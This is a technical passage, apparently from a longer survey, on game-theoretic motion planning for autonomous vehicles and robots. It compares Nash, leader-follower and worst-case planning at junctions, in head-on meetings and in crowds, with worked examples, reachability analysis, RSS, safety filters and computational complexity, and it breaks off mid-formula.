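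Naidja and colleagues measure how far a pair of plans is from equilibrium by adding up what each agent could save by changing its plan alone. At the crossing, if both cars go, A could save 96 and B 99, so the measure is 195. If both yield, it is 5 + 2 = 7. It is zero at both equilibria, so minimising it finds an equilibrium but gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Their solver checks only a random sample of alternative plans, so it can return zero when a better plan exists.

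### Fixed schedules and rules that react

A single agent with a perfect model moves the same way whether it follows a fixed schedule (open-loop) or a rule that reacts to the situation (feedback). With several agents, the two can lead to different equilibria.

The crossing can be split into two stages. A decides in stage 1 whether to go, and B decides in stage 2, when A is either in the junction or not. With open-loop plans, B fixes its action before stage 1. "B goes, A yields" is then an equilibrium, because if B will go regardless, A prefers yielding at a cost of 4 to going at a cost of 100. "A goes, B yields" is also an equilibrium.

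With feedback plans, B chooses after seeing where A is. If A is in the junction, B's cost is 1 for yielding and 100 for going, so B yields. If A has stopped, B goes. A can predict this, so it compares a cost of 0 for going with a cost of 4 for yielding, and goes. A feedback equilibrium requires every agent's rule to be a best response in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. Only "A goes, B yields" meets that requirement, because the other open-loop equilibrium relied on B going even if A was already in front of it.

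Feedback can leave both players worse off. In another two-stage game by Starr and Ho, both players choose at the same time in each stage. Their costs are 3 and 2 in the open-loop equilibrium, but 4 each in the feedback equilibrium. With feedback, each knows that the other will do whatever is best in stage 2, which rules out the sequence of moves that would have given both lower costs.

For continuous motion, the difference comes down to one term. Let λ_i be the sensitivity of agent i's cost to a small shift in the state x, and let H_i = L_i + λ_i·f combine its running cost with the dynamics, here in continuous time. If the other agents follow rules u_j = γ_j(x, t), then

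dλ_i/dt = −∂H_i/∂x − Σ_{j≠i} (∂H_i/∂u_j)(∂γ_j/∂x).

The sum accounts for the others' reactions. A shift in the state changes their actions, which in turn change agent i's cost. With fixed schedules nobody reacts, so the sum is zero. It is also zero in two-player zero-sum games, because the opponent has already chosen an action from which small changes have no first-order effect on either player. The problem is therefore much less visible in Isaacs's pursuit games.

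A planner that replans several times a second reacts to the current situation, as do the drivers around it, so a feedback equilibrium describes their behavior better than an open-loop one. Most planners nevertheless compute open-loop equilibria, because they take less computation, and rely on replanning to supply the feedback. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for agents that rank their goals strictly, for example by putting obeying the speed limit before arriving early.

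Replanning corrects for surprises, but each new plan still treats the others' schedules as fixed, so it can't account for B braking in response to A edging forward. In the two-stage crossing, if A starts with the open-loop equilibrium in which it yields, replanning comes too late to help because A has already stopped.

### Two equilibria at one crossing

The most serious objection to Nash planning is that most encounters have several equilibria. When both cars at the crossing decide at the same time, they collide if each plans for the equilibrium in which it goes first, and both yield if each plans for the one in which the other goes first. Choosing which equilibrium to plan for therefore poses the same problem as the original game.

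In a third equilibrium, the cars choose at random. If A goes with probability p, B's expected cost is 100p for going and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p for yielding. B is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 2/101. If B goes with probability q, A's expected cost is 100q for going and 4q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − q for yielding. Setting these equal gives q = 5/101.

This mixed equilibrium gives neither car priority and needs no agreement about who goes first, but it is nearly useless. Both cars yield in about 93% of encounters, and they collide with probability 10/10,201, or about 0.1%, which is far too high for a junction. A's expected cost is 4.95 and B's is 1.98, barely less than the 5 and 2 they incur when both yield.

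It is also an odd prediction of how people drive, because each driver's probability of going depends only on the other driver's costs. If A's cost of yielding doubled, to 8 when B goes and 10 when both yield, A would go as often as before, while B would go with probability 10/102, about twice as often. Few people would expect a driver to go more often because the other driver is in a hurry.

Randomising makes more sense for an agent that gains from being hard to predict, such as the player being chased in tag, than for a car at a junction, which gains from being easy to predict. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) presents a method in which players prepare several trajectories and choose among them at random, and tests it on tag.

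### Left or right, before or after

Separate equilibria exist because one agent can pass another on either side. Two paths with the same endpoints belong to the same homotopy class if one can be bent gradually into the other without touching an obstacle. A path to the left of a pedestrian cannot be bent into one to the right without passing through the pedestrian, so the two belong to different classes. Each class has its own best path, which any small change makes worse. If the pedestrian's path is also better than any small variation of it, the two paths form a local equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains from a small change of plan. At a crossing, going before or after the other car also separates paths into two classes, with time as the extra dimension.

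In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) looked for local equilibria by starting a solver from many random guesses. For two agents whose paths crossed, they found two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and the agent that went first had a slightly lower cost. For three agents they found eight. In six, the agents passed one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order. In the other two, which had the lowest costs for every agent, all three circled the middle like cars on a roundabout, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

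Eight is the expected number if each of the three pairs can pass in two ways, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. By the same reasoning, five agents form ten pairs and have up to 1,024 combinations, although geometry may rule many of them out.

A solver that starts from a single guess finds only one of these equilibria. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* describes a planner that first lists the classes, keeps the most promising combinations, solves a game for each and uses the solution that scores best. It adds a penalty for switching class when it replans, so that a robot doesn't start to the left and then change direction. In 100 simulated encounters of three robots, the robots took 16.1 seconds on average to finish, compared with 17.7 seconds with a game solver that didn't consider classes. But one program chose the classes for all three robots, so their choices could not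 conflict.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium beforehand

Every agent could pick the equilibrium with the lowest total cost, as in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*. At the crossing, both cars would then plan for A to go first, and neither would need enforcement to keep to that plan. However, this criterion again raises the question of how to compare one driver's costs with another's. It also fails when two equilibria have the same total cost, as when two identical cars meet in a narrow street.

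Game theorists have other criteria, such as risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out in a 1988 book on equilibrium selection. It favours the equilibrium that is more costly to leave. For two players with two options each, that is the one with the larger product of the extra costs each player would face by deviating alone. If A goes first, deviating alone would cost A an extra 5 and B an extra 99, for a product of 495. If B goes first, the extra costs are 96 for A and 2 for B, for a product of 192. Risk dominance therefore also puts A first, and multiplying B's costs by 5 would not change that. The cars still need to know each other's costs and use the same criterion.

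Right-of-way rules require much less, because a driver only has to see who is on the right or who arrived first. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, tested such a rule in simulation. Two cars met in a narrow passage where one had to pull into a side path. They got through in all 100 runs when both were committed to the same equilibrium, and in none when they were committed to opposite ones. When both followed the rule that the car closer to the conflict area goes first, they got through in 76. The cars usually agreed on which was closer, but when their distances were almost equal, noise and delay could make them disagree. Against a car that was already committed to one equilibrium, the rule succeeded in only 48 to 65 of 100 runs.

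The rule in this test depended on a measurement that can be nearly equal for both agents. "Give way to the right" is less sensitive to noise, but it doesn't cover two cars meeting head-on.

### Letting one agent commit first

In a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, one agent commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The leader solves

minimise over u_L:  J_L(u_L, BR(u_L)),

where BR(u_L) is the follower's best response. At the crossing, the leader always goes and the follower always yields, whichever car leads, so the choice between equilibria disappears.

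*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses this order of moves to stop an endless regress in which A's plan depends on B's, which depends on A's. The automated car moves first, and the human driver sees its move and responds. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* recommends the Nash model where agents negotiate at the same time and the Stackelberg model where one commits before the other.

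A leader can lower its own cost by leaving more of the swerving to the follower. In the original head-on meeting, with the discomfort term, the follower swerves by (1 − x1)/2. A leader who knows this minimises x1² + ((1 − x1)/2)² and swerves by only 0.2, instead of 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium, while the follower swerves by 0.4. The leader's cost falls from 0.222 to 0.20, the follower's rises to 0.32, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 0.67 to 0.60. This fits the complaint, which Peters and colleagues repeat in their paper on strategy alignment, that leader-follower planners make the leader undesirably aggressive.

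Each agent would therefore like to lead. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) points out that two cars without a radio link cannot agree on which one leads. If both believe they are leading, they crash, and if both believe they are following, both yield. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the controller its role as an input. *Who Plays First?* (2024) computes the order of moves with the lowest total cost for air traffic, drones and delivery trucks. Both approaches suit a fleet or an airspace where someone has the authority to assign roles, but strangers at a junction have nobody to assign them.

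A leader must also make its commitment visible. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated encounters in which the follower learns the leader's strategy only by watching. A strategy can do badly when the follower has to infer it, even one that would be excellent if the follower knew it. A leader may therefore gain by choosing a slightly worse strategy that is easier to infer.

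### Reading the other agent's choice from its motion

A planner can also consider all the equilibria and infer from the other agent's movements which one it is following. In the 2020 study of strategy alignment, Peters and colleagues had a robot compute equilibria from 50 random starting guesses and give each a weight. Every tenth of a second, the robot compared each equilibrium's predicted positions with the actual ones, raised the weights of the equilibria that fitted, and followed its own part of the most likely one. Across 100 simulated encounters with two people, this lowered the costs of the robot and of both people, compared with a robot that stuck to a randomly chosen equilibrium.

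The people were simulated too, and were programmed to agree on an equilibrium from the start. The baseline was also easy to beat, since a robot that picks one of eight equilibria at random will usually pick the wrong one. The result shows that inference works when people play some equilibrium, but whether they do is the point in dispute.

If both agents wait to see what the other does, they may wait forever. Qi and colleagues mention news reports of driverless cars from the same company getting stuck facing each other, and note that identical programs in identical positions have no way to take different roles. Their remedy gives each car a number, called its opinion, which is positive for going and negative for yielding. Each car estimates the other's opinion from its motion and pushes its own towards the opposite sign. If each car responds strongly enough to the other's estimated opinion,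 indecision is unstable, and any small difference grows until one goes and the other yields. In the narrow-passage simulation, this method succeeded in all 100 runs against every type of opponent, including a copy of itself. So far it covers only two agents with two options.

A driver who learns that a robot always adapts to the other agent's choice can go first every time. At the crossing, A's loss would then be 4 at each encounter instead of 0, which is still far better than a crash. Inference is the most convincing of the replies for meetings between strangers because it needs no prior agreement and can take its starting guess from a right-of-way rule.

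### When the others' costs are unknown

All of this assumes that A knows what B wants. If it doesn't, A can try to estimate B's goals from B's motion. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) describes B's cost by a few unknown numbers θ, such as its desired speed and lane. The planner guesses θ, solves the game, and compares B's predicted motion with its observed motion. It then calculates how a small change in θ would change the prediction, moves θ in the direction that makes the observations more likely, and repeats. In *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives* (Liu, 2023), a master's thesis that extends this work, simulated cars that estimated the others' goals while merging into traffic with up to six other cars did nearly as well as cars that knew everyone's goals.

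A leader can learn a follower's goal faster by provoking an informative reaction. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the leader chooses motions that would make followers with different goals respond as differently as possible. The simulated robots identified the follower's goal faster this way than with random motions. A car that tested other drivers in this way would need strict limits.

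A single best estimate can mislead. For example, if a pedestrian might turn left or right, the average of the two is a poor prediction. Liu also trained a neural network to produce a range of possible goals, but when the observed motion was unlike anything in its training data, the network could make wrong predictions with high confidence.

Laine and colleagues plan for several possibilities at once by adding a copy of B to the game for each hypothesis about its goal. Each copy is responsible for avoiding the ego car. Its cost is multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of its hypothesis, and added to the ego car's own cost. In the meeting with the hard rule, suppose the ego agent swerves first and the other makes up the rest. The ego agent minimises x1² + (p/(1 − p))(1 − x1)², which gives x1 = p. If it is 90% sure that the other agent is coming towards it, it does 90% of the swerving.

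This is an elegant way to move between caution and assertiveness, but it is risky at low probabilities. If the ego agent assigns a 10% probability to an oncoming car, it does a tenth of the swerving, and if the car appears, its driver must do the other nine tenths.

### When people are not fully rational

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* lists the strong assumption of rationality among the main limits of Nash planning. A person at a junction does not solve a game to decide what to do, and may be distracted by a phone.

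Planners can use a weaker form of the assumption. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models the human driver as a follower who usually chooses well but sometimes poorly, with actions drawn from a probability distribution. Qi and colleagues assume only that the other driver is willing to take some action that belongs to an acceptable outcome. Even when a person among two robots ignored the game and walked unpredictably, the homotopy-based planner switched to another equilibrium and steered the robots around the person, while the solver without homotopy classes crashed. That test covered only one arrangement of agents, in a laboratory where cameras tracked everyone's position.

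The higher the cost of a crash, the less irrationality a Nash planner can tolerate. Suppose A plans for the equilibrium in which B yields, but B fails to yield with probability ε. A's expected cost is 100ε if it goes and 5 − ε if it yields, so going is better as long as ε is below 5/101, or about 5%. If a crash costs 100,000 instead of 100, which is more realistic relative to a few seconds of delay, the limit falls to about 1 in 20,000. A planner cannot establish from watching a driver approach for a few seconds that she is that reliable.

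## The case for preparing for the worst the others can do

Worst-case planning removes the need to judge how reliable the other driver is. Braking for a car that would have stopped anyway loses a few seconds, and such losses average out over many trips. But if the planner wrongly expects the other car to stop, someone may die, and no later good decision makes up for that. Supporters of min-max planning therefore call a plan safe only if it avoids a collision whatever the others do.

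### How much evidence a gamble needs

At the crossing, as shown earlier, A should go only if it estimates the chance of B going at below 5/101 (about 5%) when a crash has a cost of 100, or below about 1 in 20,000 when the cost is 100,000. A worst-case planner yields regardless of that chance. If the chance is really 1% and a crash has a cost of 100, yielding has an expected cost of 4.99, compared with 1 for going.

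The argument for accepting this loss is that A rarely knows how likely B is to fail. To show with 95% confidence that drivers like B meet the 1-in-20,000 limit, an engineer would have to watch about 60,000 of them and see none fail. Drivers may also react differently once A's software changes, in which case the engineer would have to start the count again.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) make the same argument about whole vehicles in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimate that a human driver's risk of a fatal accident is one in a million per hour, and expect society to demand one in a billion from machines. Testing whether a machine meets that standard would take about 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. They don't think simulation can replace this testing, because a simulator that correctly predicts how people react to one driving policy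 may be wrong about the next. All three worked for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems with a commercial interest in a cheaper kind of proof, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest.

### From pursuit to collision avoidance

The pursuer in Isaacs's games wants to catch the evader. The pilot of an approaching aircraft does not, but if the ego agent knows nothing about that pilot's intentions and wants a guarantee, it has to do the same calculation as the evader. The calculation stays the same with more than two agents because, as Starr points out, min-max planning is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which one opponent chooses the actions of all the other agents and tries to maximize the ego agent's cost.

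*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart horizontally under American rules. One aircraft tries to keep its distance, and the engineer assumes that the other tries to get too close. The engineer starts from the states in which they are already too close and works backwards to find every earlier state from which the second aircraft could force them together. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published a time-dependent version of this method in 2005, which *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) still cites alongside Isaacs's book.

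Researchers have also applied the method to driving. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 study of cars weaving across each other's lanes. The study's planner treated any human action that would leave the automated car without an escape manoeuvre as an emergency.

### The smallest gap a driver can guarantee

Let ℓ(x) be the gap between two vehicles in state x, which is zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. Write u for the ego agent's control and d for the other's. The value function V is the smallest gap that the ego agent can guarantee between the present time t and the end of the horizon T:

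V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest ℓ(x(s)) with s between t and T.

The ego agent maximises here because a larger gap is better. Setting the cost J_i to the negative of the smallest gap gives the min-max problem defined earlier.

If V is positive, the ego agent can stay clear whatever the other does. The states with V ≤ 0, where the other can force a collision however well the ego agent drives, make up the unavoidable-collision set, which engineers call the backward reachable tube. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) defines it as the states from which a disturbance can force the system into the target "despite the action of the controller". For a wall, this set consists of the inevitable collision states described earlier, but for another vehicle it also depends on everything that vehicle could do.

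V satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives in this form:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0,  with V(x, T) = ℓ(x),

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

Here f is the dynamics, ∇V lists how fast V changes with each part of the state, and their product is the rate at which the vehicles' motion changes V. At time T no time remains for the vehicles to move, so the guaranteed gap is the present gap, and a solver works backwards from there. If the closest approach is still to come, the first term is zero, so the guaranteed gap stays constant as long as both sides choose their best actions. If the vehicles are at their closest now, the second term is zero and V equals the present gap.

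One car following another gives a case simple enough to solve by hand. A drives at speed v_A behind B, which drives at v_B, with a gap g between them. A can brake at up to b_A and B at up to b_B. The worst thing B can do is brake as hard as possible, and A's best reply is to do the same. If B brakes harder than A can and the horizon is long enough for both to stop, then

V = g + v_B²/(2b_B) − v_A²/(2b_A).

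Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, and A can brake at 6 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². A needs 33.3 metres to stop and B needs 25, so V = g − 8.3 metres. B can therefore force a collision even when the cars are 8 metres apart. While both brake fully, V stays constant, as the equation requires. If A holds its speed while B brakes, V falls by 20 metres per second, so a delay of a tenth of a second reduces A's guaranteed gap by 2 metres.

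Bansal and colleagues let the other agent respond to the ego agent's control at the same instant, but not in advance. They do this because a guarantee has to cover everything the other agent might do, including an action that happens to be the worst reply to the ego agent's control. They don't believe that a gust of wind or a distracted driver can actually react that fast. The practical obstacle is computation, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables when the solver uses a grid, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes.

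### Planning a schedule or planning a reaction

The solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is a feedback rule, since it gives the best control for every state the ego agent might find itself in. A planner can also apply min-max to fixed schedules, and then it becomes more pessimistic. For two time steps, the two problems are:

fixed schedule: min over u(0) and u(1), max over d(0) and d(1), of J;

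feedback rule: min over u(0), max over d(0), min over u(1), max over d(1), of J.

With a feedback rule, the ego agent chooses its second action after seeing the other agent's first. A fixed schedule is a feedback rule that prescribes the same actions whatever the ego agent sees, so the best rule's guarantee is always at least as good as the best schedule's.

Correcting for B's movements along the way is often much better than following a fixed schedule. Suppose each second B may end up as much as 2 metres nearer or further than A forecast. Over 5 seconds these errors can add up to 10 metres, so A needs 10 metres to spare if it follows a fixed schedule. If A instead corrects each second's error during the next second, it never needs more than 2 metres.

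Sometimes the only safe fixed schedule is to stand still. For example, when a pedestrian may step left or right, a robot that must commit to a path now cannot safely pass on either side. If it can instead slow down and see which way the pedestrian steps, it can safely pass on the other side.

Zheng and colleagues find the same fault in early min-max versions of model predictive control. These controllers planned a fixed schedule even though they would replan at the next step, so they left room for errors that they would have corrected. Sometimes they found no feasible plan. The feedback version uses a tree with a branch for each action the other agent might take. The tree grows exponentially, so engineers often stop branching after the first few steps.

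### What caution costs in a head-on meeting

In the head-on meeting, each agent's cost is J_i = x_i² + (1 − x1 − x2)². Suppose agent 2 may choose any swerve from −0.5, which takes it into agent 1's way, to 1. As long as agent 1 swerves by 0.75 or less, the worst reply is −0.5, and agent 1's cost is

x1² + (1.5 − x1)².

This falls until x1 reaches 0.75, where it equals 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. If agent 1 swerves further, the worst reply is 1, which makes the clearance far too large, and the cost is 2x1², which rises with x1. The worst-case planner therefore swerves by 0.75 and guarantees a cost of at most 1.125.

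If both agents plan this way, the clearance is 1.5 and each incurs a cost of 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125. This is lower than in the worst case either prepared for, but nearly four times the Nash cost of 0.222. Part of the excess arises because the cost function penalises too much clearance as heavily as too little. If it penalised only too little clearance, each agent's cost would be 0.5625, still about two and a half times the Nash cost.

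When both players use min-max strategies, one of them can do better than at the Nash equilibrium. This happens in an example of Starr's in which both players have limited controls, though the other player does worse.

A worst-case planner is also easy to exploit. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 will swerve by 0.75, its best response is to swerve by only 0.125. Agent 2's cost is then 0.031 and agent 1's is 0.578.

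### Guarding against reasonable mistakes only

These costs depend heavily on what agent 1 thinks the other might do. If agent 1 can rule out agent 2 steering towards it, so that x2 lies between 0 and 1, it swerves by 0.5 and guarantees a cost of at most 0.5. If both agents plan this way, each has a cost of 0.25.

Suppose that each agent can count on the other to swerve by at least 0.2. Each then swerves by 0.4, which meets that minimum and matches the joint plan, at a cost of 0.20. Agent 1 could cheat by swerving only 0.3, as in the discussion of joint plans, but this would also meet the minimum. Agent 2's cost would rise to 0.25, still within its guarantee of 0.32. A shared minimum standard of behaviour can thus avoid most of the waste of worst-case planning, without either agent needing to know the other's costs.

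Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to write down such a standard for roads in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They concede that absolute safety is impossible. A car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them steers into it, and a car that avoided all such situations would have to stay in the parking lot. They turn to the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They derive five rules from it: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

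For a car following another, the first rule becomes a minimum distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to a during that time and then braking at only b_min, while the front car brakes at up to b_max. With ρ and a set to zero and the cars' physical limits for b_min and b_max, it gives the edge of the unavoidable-collision set, 8.3 metres in the earlier example. If the response time is half a second and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, the distance becomes 22 metres.

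When the gap becomes shorter than d, the rear car may take its response time but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one dangerous moment to the next, that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. In traffic, the car works out its limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest one, so it does not have to solve a game with all of them.

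The value of b_max determines how cautious the rule is. If it is infinite, every car ahead counts as standing still and the distance in the example grows to 47 metres, which would prevent normal traffic. If it is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car needs 27 metres, more than the rule requires, and may crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another.

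For oncoming cars, RSS departs further from the pure worst case by letting each driver assume that the other will brake too. The driver on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. A car that follows the rules therefore won't cause an accident, but it can still be in one. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that computes everywhere other road users could go but leaves out behaviour for which they alone would be to blame. According to the paper, both approaches can guarantee that a vehicle will not cause a collision within the next second or two.

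Later work builds on RSS. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to preventive braking in cars with human drivers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites a software library, versions that allow for uncertain perception, and a calibration against recorded driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars obeying RSS do not collide along their direction of travel.

Such proofs hold under their assumptions but don't establish how often real drivers break them. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to planners that always keep a verified emergency manoeuvre ready. These planners' guarantees often assume that other drivers obey traffic rules, and when someone does not, the emergency manoeuvre may itself cause a collision.

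### The freezing robot problem

The main objection to worst-case planners is that they are too cautious to be useful, like the planners that make robots freeze in crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010) pointed out in *Unfreezing the robot* that a usable path typically exists even when a robot freezes because its planner judges every way forward unsafe.

A worst-case planner must allow for a pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction being anywhere within 3 metres after 2 seconds. Two people standing 6 metres apart could meet in that time. In a crowd with one person per square metre, neighbours are about a metre apart and could meet in a third of a second.

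The robots that froze, however, used probabilistic forecasts rather than worst-case planning, and even perfect forecasts would not have freed them. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that if the robot treats people's trajectories as fixed, each extra person takes up more of the same floor, so the cost of its best path can only stay the same or rise. A min-max planner likewise ignores that people make room, and it also allows for people who deliberately block its way.

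Caution of this kind can be dangerous as well as slow. Trautman tested his planners in 488 runs through a university dining hall, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. In the crowd trials described earlier, the planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its runs, a figure repeated in Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. Every automated planner in those trials consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre. The evidence against min-max planning is indirect, since no planner in these trials used it, but it undermines the assumption that the most cautious plan is the safest.

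In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020) also object that a zero-sum game has only two sides. An ego car among five others therefore has to prepare for all five working together to trap it. The three researchers prefer to treat the other cars as hostile only for the first part of the planning horizon.

### Stepping in only near danger

Defenders of worst-case planning can answer that it doesn't have to drive the car. An ordinary planner can choose the actions, while a safety filter checks them against the worst case and steps in when necessary. Zheng and colleagues give the simplest version as a switch:

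use the planned action if V(x) ≥ δ; otherwise use the backup action,

where δ is a small safety margin. In the car-following example, with V = g − 8.3 metres and δ = 2 metres, A drives as it likes at 20 m/s while the gap is at least 10.3 metres, and brakes hard when it is shorter. The 2 metres cover what A would lose if it held its speed for a tenth of a second before the next check.

A gentler filter changes the planned action as little as it can. It uses a barrier function B(x), which is zero or positive only in states that the ego agent can keep safe, and picks the action closest to the planned one that satisfies

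B(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) B(x(k)).

With γ = 0.2, a margin of 10 metres may shrink to 8 in one step and to 6.4 in the next, so the car slows gradually as it nears the limit. A good barrier function is hard to design by hand, so *CN-CBF* (2026) trains neural networks to supply one for robots among moving obstacles, using the worst-case value function as the target.

On a road, where gaps are long compared with the distance a car needs to react, such a filter can stay inactive most of the time. In a dense crowd, if pedestrians may do anything they physically can, V is negative almost everywhere, so the filter would always be active and the robot would freeze again. A filter for crowds therefore needs to assume a smaller set of pedestrian actions.

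Lo, Fernandez and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*. Their robot predicts normal behaviour for most of an encounter and considers the worst case only at the final moment, when a collision could happen. That worst case includes only a limited change in a pedestrian's speed. When necessary, the robot slows to 0.3 m/s instead of stopping, because people easily avoid slow objects. The planner had no collisions with any of the pedestrian types they modelled and avoided 55% of the unexpected stops that a baseline planner made. But they counted a collision only if the robot came within 0.8 metres of someone while moving faster than 0.3 m/s, so a slow bump would not have counted.

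A filter can also act too late. If another car cuts in so closely that the ego car immediately enters the unavoidable-collision set, no backup action can help. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the filter may have to intervene before the other car moves, whenever the planner predicts a cut-in that would make a collision unavoidable. This brings back some of the caution that the filter was meant to avoid, and its usefulness again depends on predicting what the other driver will do.

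## What each strategy costs to compute

The three strategies differ widely in how much computation they need. A planner that replans ten times a second has a tenth of a second to find each plan, and this limit often rules out a strategy that would otherwise suit the situation.

### A table of candidate trajectories

Suppose an engineer gives each of N agents k candidate trajectories, for example a few paths combined with a few speed profiles. A table of all combinations has k^N cells, each holding N costs, one per agent. With 100 candidates per agent, three agents have a million combinations and five have ten billion. If computing one cost takes a microsecond, filling in the table takes 3 seconds for three agents and about 14 hours for five.

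Joint-cost planning needs one pass through the table. The planner adds up the weighted costs in each cell and keeps a cell with the lowest sum. At least one such cell always exists.

Finding a Nash equilibrium takes more checking. Each agent has k − 1 other trajectories that might be better for it, so a direct check needs N(k − 1) comparisons per cell. With three agents, that is 297 per cell and nearly 300 million for the whole table. A faster method is to hold the others' trajectories fixed, mark the lowest-cost of one agent's 100 options, and repeat this for every agent and every combination of the others' trajectories. Any cell with a mark from every agent is an equilibrium. This takes N passes, so for three agents it takes only about three times as much computation as the joint search.

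More seriously, there may be no such cell. Suppose a racing car tries to overtake on whichever side the car in front leaves open, while the car in front tries to cover the side its rival chooses. Whatever the two choose, one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomising. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and here each car would pick each side half the time.

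A worst-case planner needs only the ego agent's own costs, so with three agents it needs one million values instead of three million. The reduction is far greater if the ego agent's cost is its own effort plus a separate term for each neighbour. The worst that one neighbour can do then doesn't depend on the others, so the planner can compare its 100 trajectories with each neighbour's 100 in turn. With four neighbours, this takes 40,000 comparisons instead of ten billion. A joint planner cannot treat the neighbours separately, because B's trajectory has to suit both A and C.

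### Linear programs and PPAD

A worst-case planner may also randomise. Let a_rs be A's cost when A uses trajectory r and B uses trajectory s, and let p_r be the probability that A picks r. The best randomised security strategy solves

minimise v, subject to Σ_r p_r a_rs ≤ v for every s, Σ_r p_r = 1 and p_r ≥ 0.

Each inequality keeps A's average cost against one of B's trajectories at or below v. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If A and B each have 100 trajectories, the program has 101 unknowns and 100 main inequalities, which is small by modern standards.

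At the go-or-yield crossing, A's best randomised worst-case strategy is to go with probability 1/101. Its average cost is then at most 4.95 whatever B does, compared with a maximum of 5 if it always yields. To reduce this bound by 0.05, A has to drive into the junction without regard to B in, on average, one of every 101 encounters. Few engineers would accept that, so worst-case motion planners normally don't randomise.

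Mixed Nash equilibria, in which players randomise, are much harder to find. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and separately Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, proved in the 2000s that finding one is PPAD-complete. This holds even for two players and even for close approximations.

PPAD is a class of problems that Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Solving one is like searching a maze of one-way corridors in which each room has at most one entrance and one exit. A walker starts in a room with an exit but no entrance. Corridors never merge and the maze is finite, so the walk must end in a room with no exit. The task is to find such a room. Following the corridors works, but the walk can be extremely long, because a maze that takes 100 bits to describe can have 2^100 rooms, about 10^30.

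PPAD contains the problems that one can translate into such a maze. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if one can also translate every such maze into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast way through every maze, and most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists. The label "NP-complete" doesn't fit because NP-complete problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, and a mixed equilibrium always does.

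The result has limited relevance to motion planning because it concerns the hardest games one can construct and mixed equilibria, in which agents choose their actions at random. The crossing has two pure equilibria that are easy to find, and its mixed equilibrium is nearly useless.

### One large problem for everyone's cost

Real vehicles don't choose from a list of 100 trajectories. For continuous motion, joint-cost planning becomes a single optimal control problem:

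minimise μ_1 J_1 + … + μ_N J_N over all states and controls,

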